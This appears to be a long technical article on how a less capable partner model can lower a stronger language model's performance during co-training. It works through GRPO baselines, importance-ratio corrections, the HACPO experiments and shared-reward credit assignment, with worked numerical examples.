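# How a Less Capable Partner Degrades a Stronger Model in Co-Training

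## What counts as a weaker partner and what counts as harm

Co-training means training two or more models so that what one does affects what the others learn. Developers of language models do it to save compute, to build teams of models that work on one task, or to have one model grade more text than people could read. The models are rarely equally capable. How the weaker model might benefit from the stronger one is fairly easy to see, but its effect on the stronger model is less obvious.

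*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A website for solving mathematical problems keeps a small model for users who want a fast answer and a larger one for requests where accuracy matters more. Each user uses only one of the models, but both train on the same problems, and a program checks every attempt. Producing and checking attempts often takes up most of the computation in training, so letting each model learn from the other's attempts as well as its own would make more use of that work. The small model would presumably gain from the larger one's solutions. It is less clear whether the larger model would gain from the small one's attempts, many of which are wrong, or end up worse.

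A model's solo score is its score on a task when it works alone, and the joint score is the score the two models achieve together. The stronger model is the one with the higher solo score, and the other is the weaker partner. The capability gap is the difference between their solo scores. If the stronger model solves 70% of a test set alone and the weaker partner solves 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points.

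### Attempts, rewards and updates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A rule that gives each possible next action a probability is called a policy, so a language model is a policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a solution to an algebra problem. Because the draws are random, a model that tries the same problem four times will usually produce four different rollouts.

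Each rollout then receives a reward, a number for how good it was. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the answer, for example against a known solution or by running unit tests on code. No such program exists for essays or advice, so developers often use a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. The difference matters for pairings because a checking program gives the same text the same grade whichever model wrote it. A weaker partner can therefore give the stronger model many bad attempts, but it cannot raise their grades.

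A raw reward is hard to learn from, since one point on an easy problem is routine and one point on a hard problem is an achievement. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, usually an average, and call the difference the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule that a whole family of methods shares:

change in weights ∝ advantage × ∇ log(probability of the rollout)

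The last term is the direction of change in the model's weights that makes the rollout more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the method in this family that matters most for what follows. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to reduce the compute required by an older method, which needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward across the model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which gives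 the correct attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any clumsy steps on the way to the right answer. One update then makes the correct attempt somewhat more likely and the three wrong ones somewhat less likely. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

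Developers often take several update steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them. The importance ratio corrects for this difference. It is the probability the learner now gives a token divided by the probability given by the model that generated it. The ratio starts at 1, and GRPO stops pushing the token's probability once the ratio has passed a set limit in the desired direction. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further upward push after it reaches 0.12. If a different model generated the rollouts, the ratio may be far from 1 before the first step.

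Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. With one success in eight attempts, the division gives the successful rollout an advantage of about 2.65; with four successes in eight, each successful rollout gets 1. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it gives more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Lambert points out that a lone success on a hard problem may be the rollout most worth learning from, and that it counts for less without the division. The choice also matters when two models are paired, because adding the other model's attempts to the group changes both its average and its standard deviation.

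### Distillation

Distillation replaces the reward with another model's probabilities. A student model learns to match a teacher, which supplies a probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the token that came next. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when the two agree. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19 with the teacher as P and about 0.22 with the student as P. The order also changes which errors the divergence penalizes. When the teacher is P, it penalizes the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely, and when the student is P, for producing tokens the teacher rates as unlikely.

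If the teacher writes the text on which the two models' probabilities are compared, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher does not make them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Lambert gives a token's advantage as the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, so a token that the teacher rates at 0.5 and the student at 0.25 gets about +0.69. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess coach grading every move, whereas reinforcement learning provides only the result of the game. However, the formula does not take into account whether the answer is correct. The divergence between the models reaches zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so a student that starts out better than its teacher can reach zero only by getting worse.

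### How a partner reaches the stronger model

A weaker partner has at least six routes of influence:

- Its attempts enter the training data. The stronger model updates on rollouts that the partner wrote, as it might on the mathematics website.
- Its actions affect a shared reward. Each model does part of a job and both receive the score for the whole, so good work by the stronger model can earn nothing.
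- Its tokens enter a shared text. At a handoff one model stops writing and the other continues the same text, mistakes included.
- Its probabilities become the target, with the partner as the teacher in distillation.
- Its answers enter the context. The stronger model reads what the partner wrote before it commits to an answer of its own.
- Its verdicts become the reward, because the partner does the grading.

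Some of these routes need no training. If two finished models discuss a question and the weaker one talks the stronger one out of a correct answer, the damage ends with the conversation because the stronger model's weights haven't changed. Damage through training data, rewards or targets does change the weights, so it remains after the partner is removed. Many systems combine several routes. For example, two models that discuss a problem during training and then share a reward for the final answer influence each other through both the context and the reward, and a drop in the score is not enough to tell which route caused it.

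### Three tests of harm

The simplest form of harm is decline, meaning the stronger model scores lower on its own after co-training than before. Checking for it requires two solo tests of that model, one before co-training and one after.

A model can also improve and still lose out, if it ends below what the same compute would have given it alone. This is a forgone gain. The idea is older than language models. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, wrote about image classifiers that learn from a related set of pictures as well as their own, and they defined negative transfer by the condition

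risk of A(S, T) > risk of A(∅, T)

Here A is the learning algorithm, S the outside data, T the learner's own data, and risk the expected error on the learner's own task. Both sides use the same algorithm, because comparing against the best possible method for T would mix up the effect of the outside data with the effect of a worse algorithm. In a pairing, S is the partner's contribution and T is the stronger model's own rollouts. Wang and colleagues also note that negative transfer depends on how much good data the learner has of its own. With more of it, the learner does better alone, so outside data can more easily hurt its performance. By the same logic, a strong model with a good training recipe has more to lose from a partner than a weak one does.

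"The same compute" is ambiguous when two models pool their attempts, because each trains on twice as many rollouts as it produced. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each paired model with two kinds of solo training. The first produces the same number of rollouts but makes half as many updates. The second makes the same number of updates but produces twice as many rollouts. A pairing could easily beat the first and lose to the second, and which comparison matters more depends on whether rollouts are the main constraint or are plentiful.

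The remaining test concerns the team. A team loss occurs when the joint score falls below the solo score of the best member, with that member's weights unchanged. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, borrow the standard from research on human groups, where strong synergy means that a team at least matches its best member and weak synergy only that it beats the members' average. They measure the shortfall as a fraction:

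relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If one model scores 80 alone, its partner scores 60 and the two together score 72, the team beats their average of 70 but falls 10% short of the better model. Matching the better model is also a modest standard. A partner that solves 60 problems out of 100 may well solve 8 that the better model misses. A team that always picked the right answer when either model found it would then score 88. A team also uses more compute per answer than a single model, so a team that only ties its best member gains nothing from the extra compute.

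The tests can disagree about the same result, as these invented scores for a stronger model show:

| Case | Solo score at start | Solo score after pairing | Solo score after same compute alone | Joint score | Decline | Forgone gain | Team loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled attempts | 60 | 66 | 72 | none | no | yes | does not apply |
| Faulty training recipe | 60 | 57 | 54 | none | yes | no | does not apply |
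| Discussion, no training | 80 | 80 | 80 | 72 | no | no | yes |
| Shared reward | 60 | 58 | 68 | 70 | yes | yes | no |

Comparing only the start and finish of the run with pooled attempts would suggest that it succeeded, although the stronger model ended six points lower than it would have alone. With the faulty recipe, the same comparison would make the partner look harmful, although the stronger model would have got even worse by itself. With the shared reward, the joint score of 70 looks healthy because the two models have learned to work together, but the stronger one now does worse when used alone. That loss matters a great deal on the mathematics website, where each model answers by itself, but it may hardly matter for a product that always runs the pair.

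### Size, skill and partners that keep learning

The weaker partner is often the smaller model, but not always. Zhang and colleagues measured two base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) and one with 4 billion. The larger model had the higher average over seven mathematics benchmarks, 41.2% to 33.8%. But the smaller one was stronger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where it led 61.6% to 44.5%. After each had trained alone with GRPO, the larger model led on GSM8K too, 88.5% to 82.4%. Models of the same size can also differ in strength. Two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 that differed only in their later training averaged 63.5% and 78.9%.

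Thinking Machines note that small models with stronger training often beat larger generalists in the domain they trained for. Parameter counts are therefore a poor way to identify the weaker partner. A claim that a weaker partner did harm needs both models' solo scores on the task in question, measured at the time of the pairing.

The gap also changes during training, and how it changes depends on whether the partner learns. If the partner's weights are frozen, the gap widens as the stronger model improves, and a partner that was slightly behind at the start may be far behind by the end. A partner that also learns may catch up, but it brings a problem that Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the moving target. What one model needs to learn depends on what the other is currently doing, and that changes with every update. A model's expected reward can therefore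 change while the model and its task stay the same (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025).

Suppose a job succeeds only if both models do their halves correctly, and their errors are independent. The stronger model gets its half right 90% of the time and the partner 70%, so the pair completes 63% of jobs. If a bad update takes the partner down to 60%, the pair completes 54%. A developer who watched only the shared reward might conclude that the stronger model had deteriorated, even though it hadn't changed. This mistake is less likely when the models pool their attempts and a program checks them, because the grade for a given rollout stays the same and only the mix of rollouts changes. With a shared reward, or with a partner that grades, the developer has to test the stronger model alone at intervals. A second run with the partner frozen helps show how much of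 the problem came from the partner's learning, though it roughly doubles the compute.

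## Training on the weaker model's attempts

When two models pool their attempts and a program grades them, the weaker partner can affect the stronger model only by changing the mix of text it learns from. In one experiment, this lowered a strong model's score by ten percentage points, while a more careful version of the same procedure left the score about two points higher than training alone did.

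### One update from a shared pool

In the simplest procedure, naive pooling, both models get the same problem and each writes, say, ten solutions. A program marks all 20 as right or wrong. Each model then computes advantages against the average of all 20, instead of the average of its own ten, and updates on the whole pool. The models can use different tokenizers, because software can convert a partner's solution to plain text and retokenize it for the learner. On solutions of about 700 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen models and Meta's Llama models differ by only 4% in how many tokens they need. Pooling lets each model train on 20 solutions after writing only ten, although it still has to process the partner's ten to compute its own probabilities for them.

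Suppose the stronger model gets eight of its ten solutions right and the weaker one gets four. When the stronger model trains alone, its baseline is 0.8, so a correct solution is 0.2 above it and a wrong one is 0.8 below. Pooling the two models' solutions gives 12 correct out of 20, which lowers the baseline to 0.6. A correct solution is now 0.4 above and a wrong one 0.6 below, so the stronger model gets twice as much credit for routine successes and a smaller penalty for its mistakes. The pattern is the same after dividing by the standard deviation (0.40 alone, 0.49 in the pool). The advantage of a correct solution rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and that of a wrong one goes from −2.00 to −1.22. The weaker model's baseline rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so it gets less credit for its successes and a larger penalty for its mistakes.

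### Why a partner's text is different

The lower baseline looks like the obvious fault, but on the stronger model's own text it does little harm. Changing the baseline shifts the advantage of every attempt by the same amount, so it pushes all of the model's answers in the same direction, each as often as the model writes it. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so a model cannot make all its answers more likely at once, and on average the pushes cancel. With π(y) for the probability that the learner gives answer y, and b for the baseline:

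Σ π(y) × b × ∇ log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇(1) = 0

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prove that a baseline pooled across models does not bias what a model learns from its own attempts, provided the baseline for each attempt does not depend on that attempt. GRPO breaks this condition slightly because its baseline is the group's average, which includes the attempt itself. A pooled baseline can make individual updates more or less noisy, depending on whether it is closer to the ideal baseline than the model's own average is.

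The cancellation fails if the partner wrote the answers, because the sum then weights each answer by the partner's probability, μ(y), and no longer equals zero. Subtracting a baseline therefore makes the learner less likely to write what the partner tends to write, and the reward counteracts this only for the partner's correct answers.

Liu and colleagues construct a case in which training on a usually wrong partner's attempts makes the learner worse, even though every attempt is graded correctly. A question has one right answer and two wrong ones. The learner gives the right answer 33.3% of the time, a habitual wrong answer 62.7% of the time and the other wrong answer 4% of the time. The partner gives that last answer 92% of the time and each of the others 4%. If the learner trains on the partner's attempts as if they were its own, it mostly receives penalties for an answer it hardly ever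 gives. Pushing that answer down frees up probability for the other two, and most of it goes to the habitual mistake, which the learner already favours. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the probability of the right answer to 32.8% and raises that of the habitual mistake to 64.6%.

The effect is small, and in a real pool the learner's own attempts would usually outweigh it. The example proves that uncorrected partner text can push the learner in the wrong direction, but it doesn't measure how often that happens between real language models.

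### The price of correcting for authorship

The standard remedy is to weight each of the partner's attempts by the importance ratio, π(y)/μ(y). In the example above, the right answer gets a weight of 8.3, the habitual mistake 15.7 and the partner's most common answer 0.04. The average update then equals the one the learner would get from its own attempts, as long as the partner has some chance of producing every attempt the learner might produce.

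The correction costs variance. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected update is at most a constant times

1 + χ²(π‖μ) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the learner wrote the attempts itself, χ² is zero and the factor is 1. In the example the factor is 12.6, so the learner might need something like a dozen times as many attempts for an equally steady update. Most of what it needs to learn is in two answers that the partner rarely gives. Many batches will contain neither, and then one turns up with a very large weight.

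Long texts make this much worse, because the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and small differences multiply. If each token contributed a factor of only 1.01, a 700-token solution would have a factor of more than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio when Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained on solutions by the 4-billion one. It averaged about 0.90 per token, compared with 1.00 on the smaller model's own solutions. Over 700 tokens, a ratio of that size compounds to around 10⁻³⁴, so an exact correction would effectively remove the solution from training.

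Practical methods therefore use approximations. Some use the average ratio per token for the whole solution, which keeps the number close to 1. Others clip the ratio, which limits the variance but brings back some of the bias, because very unfamiliar text then gets the wrong weight or none at all. How often clipping applies depends on the pair of models. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,280 solutions per pair and found that the average ratio fell outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2 for 11% of solutions between two small Qwen models, and for 70% between Qwen3-4B-Base and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

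Another experiment kept the pooling but removed the correction. The ratio is then computed against the learner's own earlier probabilities, so it starts at 1 however unlikely the learner was to write the text, and clipping has no effect at first. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 58% on the MATH benchmark without the correction and 69% with it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base peaked near 54% without the correction, then drifted down to 46%. These are single runs, but 11 points is a large difference for a change that left the problems, the partner and the grades the same.

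### A stronger model that got worse

The best evidence on unequal models comes from Zhang and colleagues. They study heterogeneous agent collaborative reinforcement learning (HACRL), in which models share graded attempts during training and work alone afterwards. Using their method, heterogeneous agent collaborative policy optimization (HACPO), they trained pairs of models on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight solutions per problem from each model, and tested every model alone on seven mathematics benchmarks. As baselines, they trained models alone with GRPO or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one average ratio per solution. The strictest comparison is with the solo run that had twice the rollouts and updates.

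The most informative pair is Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, two versions of one model that differ only in their later training. The table gives average accuracy in percent for this pair and some others.

| Learner | Partner at the start | Start | Alone, double rollouts | Naive pooling | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B (weaker) | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (stronger) | 63.5 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
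| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base (weaker) | 44.1 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base (stronger) | 33.8 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (weaker) | 33.8 | 46.5 | 40.7 | 49.6 |

Under naive pooling, the Instruct model fell almost ten points below its starting score, with the largest drops on hard problems. It stayed at 93.6% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but fell from 69.6% to 54.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, and from 72.2% to 55.2% on a set of olympiad problems. The model had little to gain from this training, since it ended at 78.5% after training alone with GRPO.

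The weaker model's bad solutions do not seem to be the main problem. If they were, the weaker model should have benefited from co-training, since half of its training text came from a partner that was 15 points better. Instead, it fell from 63.5% to 58.3%. Both models lost 10.8 points compared with training alone on double the rollouts.

The results for the smallest Qwen model in the table support the same conclusion. It scored 4.0 points lower when it pooled with a stronger partner than when it trained alone, and 5.8 points lower when it pooled with a weaker one. So a weak partner may be somewhat worse than a strong one, but most of the loss appeared with either, and in both cases another model wrote half the text.

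The capability gap may still matter. The 8-billion-parameter model, whose partner started 2.9 points behind, lost only 1.2 points. But models that differ a lot in skill probably also differ in how they write, and these pairs can't separate the effects of the two differences. The base-model results should also be given less weight than those from the Instruct pair. The published naive-pooling scores for Qwen3-4B-Base are identical on four of the seven benchmarks whether its partner was Qwen3-1.7B-Base or a Llama model, and the complete row for the Llama partner is repeated for the 8-billion-parameter partner. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so some of them may be copying errors.

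### How HACPO repairs the pool

HACPO makes four changes to naive pooling. The first is to multiply the partner's scores by a capability ratio when computing a model's baseline. This ratio is the model's average score on the current batch divided by its partner's. In the earlier example, the stronger model's ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so its baseline is (0.8 + 2 × 0.4)/2 = 0.8, the same as it would be alone. The weaker model's ratio is 0.5, and the same calculation restores its baseline of 0.4.

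HACPO also weights the partner's attempts by skill. The stronger model's updates from the weaker partner's solutions count half, and the weaker model's updates from the stronger partner's solutions count double. Before division by the standard deviation, each of the weaker partner's correct solutions has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the stronger model, and each wrong one has −0.4. With four correct and six wrong, the advantages total 0.4 and −2.4, so the stronger model is still pushed away from the partner's text much more than towards it.

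The remaining changes deal with unfamiliar text. HACPO multiplies the importance ratio by a further power of itself, so a solution with a ratio of 0.9 is weighted at 0.81 on the mild setting and 0.66 on the strict setting, which Zhang and colleagues used for the Instruct pair. It then clips the ratio to a band that typically runs from 0.8 to 1.0. Zhang and colleagues explain that the upper limit allows partner solutions to lose weight but never gain it. A solution below the lower limit contributes nothing, and that limit rises with each update on the same batch, so less and less partner text contributes.

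Zhang and colleagues prove that the adjusted baseline equals the learner's own expected reward on average. The proof does not establish that training on the partner's text moves the learner in the right direction, and a baseline does not bias learning from a model's own text in any case. The adjusted baseline can also be wrong for a single problem, because the main formula applies a ratio computed over the whole batch to that problem's scores. If the stronger model solves an easy problem ten times out of ten and the weaker one eight times, a ratio of 2 gives a baseline of (1.0 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.3, so even a correct solution, with a reward of 1.0, counts as below average.

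Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which removed one change at a time, are more informative. In the pair with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, removing the adjusted baseline lowered the larger model's score from 60.1% to 58.6%. The skill weighting, which discounts the weaker model's attempts, made almost no difference to the larger model, which scored 60.0% without it. Removing the weighting lowered the smaller model's score from 49.3% to 46.2%, presumably because the larger model's solutions no longer counted extra.

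The controls on unfamiliar text seem to have mattered more than the skill weighting. In the pair with 4 and 8 billion parameters, training became severely unstable without clipping and settled at a lower score with a fixed limit. In the smaller pair, the extra power on the ratio raised the larger model's score on a 500-problem MATH test from 75.6% to 79.2% at the mild setting, but only to 77.0% at the strict one. Zhang and colleagues did not run these ablations on the Instruct pair, where naive pooling did the most damage, so the skill weighting may still matter when the gap between the models is 15 points.

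With all four changes, the Instruct model reached 81.8%, against 79.9% for training alone with double the rollouts. That comparison rests on one run, but Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds for the pair with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On the 500-problem test, the larger model averaged 79.9% with HACPO and 77.0% alone with double the rollouts, with a spread of less than one point between seeds. Training both models together took 5 hours and 31 minutes, compared with 6 hours and 44 minutes for the two solo runs. The stronger model therefore improved more by training with a weaker partner than by training alone on the same amount of data.

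In another experiment, they froze the 4-billion-parameter base model and trained only the smaller model, using HACPO on attempts from both. The frozen model averages 41.2% on the seven benchmarks. The smaller model passed that score during training, which made the frozen model the weaker partner. The smaller model ended at 45.2%, a little below the 46.5% it reached when trained alone, and it reached 49.3% when both models learned. The shortfall of about one point from training alone could be noise, but the four-point difference between having a frozen partner and a learning one is less likely to be.

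### Sharing less than whole attempts

A developer can also avoid most of the problems of training on another model's text by sharing less of it. Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of sharing, all built on GRPO. Their main experiment paired Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics specialist, with the general-purpose Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each model wrote five solutions per problem, and they ran each method once.

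The first method, direct pooling with the importance correction, helped the stronger policy, the mathematics specialist, during parts of training. But it hurt the weaker one more than it helped the stronger one, so average accuracy fell. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a weak partner's mistakes dragged down a strong model. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to updates that pushed the weaker model towards solutions too far from what it would normally write.

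The two models scored about the same on a separate sample of 500 MATH problems, though, with 64.8% for the "stronger" model and 65.4% for the "weaker" one. The experiment therefore can't show what a large capability gap does, but it does show that pooling can cause trouble when there is hardly any gap. This again suggests that the difference in how the models write matters in its own right.

In the second method, the models share only rewards. Each trains on its own solutions, but the partner's scores help set the baseline. This should be fairly safe because of the cancellation described earlier, and accuracy did stay close to that of solo training in every group of models tested, sometimes ending higher. A fully pooled baseline would have reversed the sign of a learner's advantage on 8% to 31% of problems, depending on the model, but the method mixed in the shared signal at only a fifth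 of full strength.

The drawback is that the partner's score doesn't include its solution. If all five of the learner's attempts fail and the partner succeeds, the pooled baseline rises above zero, which pushes the learner away from its five failures. In ordinary GRPO, the learner would get no signal. But the higher baseline doesn't push the learner towards the solution that worked, so it still has to find one by itself.

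The third method, success-gated transfer, supplies that solution. It applies only to problems on which all of the learner's own attempts fail and at least one of the partner's succeeds. The software then picks a correct partner solution and adds a small push to make it more likely, at a tenth of the strength of the main training signal. If the learner solves a given problem with probability p, the partner with probability q, and each makes K attempts, this happens with probability

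(1 − p)^K × [1 − (1 − q)^K]

If the two models have success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and make five attempts each, the stronger model receives a solution for about 3 problems in 10,000, and the weaker model for about 8 in 100. A model receives fewer solutions as it improves. In a real batch of 256 problems, one Qwen model received solutions for nine problems and the other for seven. The extra text came to less than 1% of what the models had written, whereas direct pooling required processing all of the partner's text again.

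This method did best, beating solo GRPO by about one point for the mathematics specialist and about four for the other model. It also did much better than a cruder method, in which Liu and colleagues first trained each model alone and then trained it to imitate all of its partner's correct solutions. Those models ended 8.1 and 6.9 points below solo GRPO. Even correct solutions from another model can evidently do damage, at least when the learner copies them on problems it could already solve and no longer practises on its own attempts.

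The advantage over the other methods is small. Liu, Ram and colleagues call the gains "real but modest" in *Mutual Reinforcement Learning*, a less formal account of the project, and do not consider the gap between the methods large enough to settle on one.

### What a weaker partner can add

A stronger model gains from pooling only if the weaker one contributes something the stronger one lacks. In the pair with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that the smaller model had a higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems, or 8.4%. Some of this must be luck, since each model made only a few attempts per problem, and the larger model may also have solved some of these problems, just less often. They also found problems that only the smaller model solved, but they do not report how many. They did not measure the value of these solutions separately from that of the smaller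 model's mistakes, which may also teach the larger model something.

Liu and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, though between models of nearly equal skill. When one model failed a problem, its partner solved it 21% to 26% of the time. Almost all of these problems were hard. In the easiest third, both models solved the same problems, while in the hardest third, about 15% of problems were solved by only one of the two. A partner is thus most useful on hard problems, where a learner's own attempts give it the least to learn from.

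Liu and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong format, and several of their base models started with low scores under the required format. Some of the improvement they report may therefore come from models learning from their partners how to present an answer, rather than from better mathematics. This could explain part of their largest gains, 10 to 30 points on several sets of questions, which they report for a pair of Llama and Ministral models.

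In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) at first gave their models a separate reward for correct formatting. They dropped it because the correct format spread through the group almost immediately once the models shared attempts.

SAPO (swarm sampling policy optimization) treats partner text as if the learner had written it, however low the probability the learner assigns to it. This uncorrected pooling did a lot of damage in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but it worked well in SAPO's controlled test. Eight copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters trained on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In each round, each copy trained on eight sets of solutions, some its own and some from the others. The table shows the reward that all eight collected over 2,000 rounds.

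| Own sets per round | Sets from other models | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 |

This is probably because all eight started as the same model, so the texts they shared stayed fairly close to what each would have written itself. But the 94% gain with an even split probably overstates the value of sharing. Before drawing from the pool, models that shared could discard sets in which every attempt got the same score, which provide no training signal, while models that trained alone had to keep theirs. Total reward is also higher for models that learn quickly than for models that reach the same level later.

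When six of the eight sets came from other models, the models swung sharply between learning quickly and forgetting. Amico and colleagues suggest that worse models' answers held back the better ones, and that the pool deteriorated because each model contributed too little to it. They did not test either explanation. All eight models started equal, so any differences in skill must have emerged during training. Instability from so much uncorrected text seems at least as plausible an explanation.

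Other work also suggests that a model can learn from another policy's text if the training method accounts for the difference. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* studies models that reuse their own older rollouts, which came from a slightly different policy. It finds that insisting on fresh rollouts is wasteful when generating them takes a lot of compute. In *F-TIS* (2026), models of different sizes and specialities shared attempts under GRPO. They converged about as well as models that trained only on their own attempts, and some ended up noticeably better.

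Gensyn also ran an open trial in which thousands of volunteers trained various models on their own machines. After about 175 rounds, copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters that took part in the exchange did significantly better than copies that trained in isolation. The stronger Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. The models drew attempts from the pool at random and discarded none, so they spent much of their training on attempts with no useful signal. Amico and colleagues expect that stronger models would benefit too if they could choose more carefully which attempts to learn from.

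## Sharing one reward with a weaker teammate

When models pool their attempts, as in the HACPO experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a program grades each attempt separately. That doesn't work if each model does a different part of one job. One model might plan a solution while another does the calculations, or one might decide what to look up while another runs the search. Developers often check only the final result and give every model the same reward. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each model contributed to that result.

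### A diluted signal

Take again a job that succeeds only if both models do their parts correctly, with independent errors. With p_s for the stronger model's success rate and p_w for the weaker one's,

team success = p_s × p_w

When the stronger model's success rate rises by one percentage point, the team's rises by only p_w points. The stronger model's gradient shrinks by the same factor.

The reward also gets noisier. A reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). If the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time, its reward has a variance of 0.09 when it works alone. With a partner that succeeds 50% of the time, the team succeeds 45% of the time, and the variance is 0.2475. The number of attempts needed to detect an improvement is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the improvement's effect on the reward:

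alone: 0.09 / 1² = 0.09

in the team: 0.2475 / 0.5² = 0.99

It therefore takes 11 times as many attempts to detect the same improvement in the stronger model. For the weaker partner, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.2. In general, the stronger model's factor is

(1 − p_s × p_w) / (p_w × (1 − p_s))

The factor grows as the stronger model gets better, because its rare failures are harder to pick out among its partner's frequent ones. At a success rate of 99%, the factor would be 101.

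GRPO's normalization doesn't solve this. In a team that succeeds 45% of the time, a success gets an advantage of about +1.11 and a failure about −0.90. The stronger model gets −0.90 whenever it makes a mistake, and also on half of the attempts in which it makes none. The average advantage of a correct part is still slightly positive, at about +0.10, so the updates point in the right direction on average. Dilution alone should therefore limit the stronger model's improvement rather than cause a decline, although very noisy updates could still do some damage in a short training run.

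Dilution also changes which problems the stronger model learns from, because p_w varies between problems. If the partner always fails on a problem, every team attempt scores zero and the stronger model learns nothing from that problem. Training then concentrates on problems the weaker partner can handle, even though the stronger model may have more to learn from the others.

### Learning to play safe

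So far, the stronger model's best behaviour has been the same whatever its partner does. In many tasks, the best action depends on the partner. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small game. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the same reward:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B or C |
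|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | +3 | −6 |
| Agent chooses B or C | −6 | 0 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. If the partner chooses A with probability p, the agent's choices are worth

A: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

B or C: −6p

A is the better choice only if p is above 2/5. Agents that start by choosing at random pick A a third of the time, so A gives an average reward of −3 and the other choices give −2. Both agents therefore start to avoid A, which makes it even less attractive, and they settle for a reward of 0. This is called relative overgeneralization: each agent judges an action by how well it works with the partner's current behaviour, so it undervalues actions that only work with a good partner.

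The agents in this game are equally capable, but a weaker partner could have the same effect. Suppose the partner manages to choose A only 30% of the time, however long it trains. A is then worth −3.3 to the stronger agent and B −1.8, so B is the correct adaptation to this partner.

The harm appears if a better partner takes over. With a partner that chooses A 90% of the time, A is worth +2.1 and B is worth −5.4, so a model that keeps choosing B scores 7.5 points less per game than it would by choosing A. Further training can correct this, but only if the model still tries A sometimes. If the probability of A has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the model will rarely get evidence that A is now better. A developer could tell a temporary adaptation from a lasting loss by pairing the model with a capable partner after training and seeing how quickly it recovers.

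Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, derive a similar condition for models that discuss a problem. In their simplified game of two turns, a model can give its most likely answer or contribute a partial idea, which is less likely to earn a reward immediately. If both models contribute ideas in the first turn, they do better in the second. With π for the probability that the partner contributes, contributing pays only if

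(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

where R_ind is the reward for answering independently, R_col the reward for contributing an idea, and R_syn the reward once both have contributed. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 1, the partner has to contribute at least 75% of the time.

Park and colleagues also simulated longer games of 10 and 20 turns. An agent whose partner contributed at a fixed rate of 50%, 60% or 70% tended to avoid collaborating, while two agents that learned together collaborated much more. These simulations used randomly drawn rewards and no language models, but they suggest that a partner that keeps learning can be better for the stronger model than one whose behavior is fixed.

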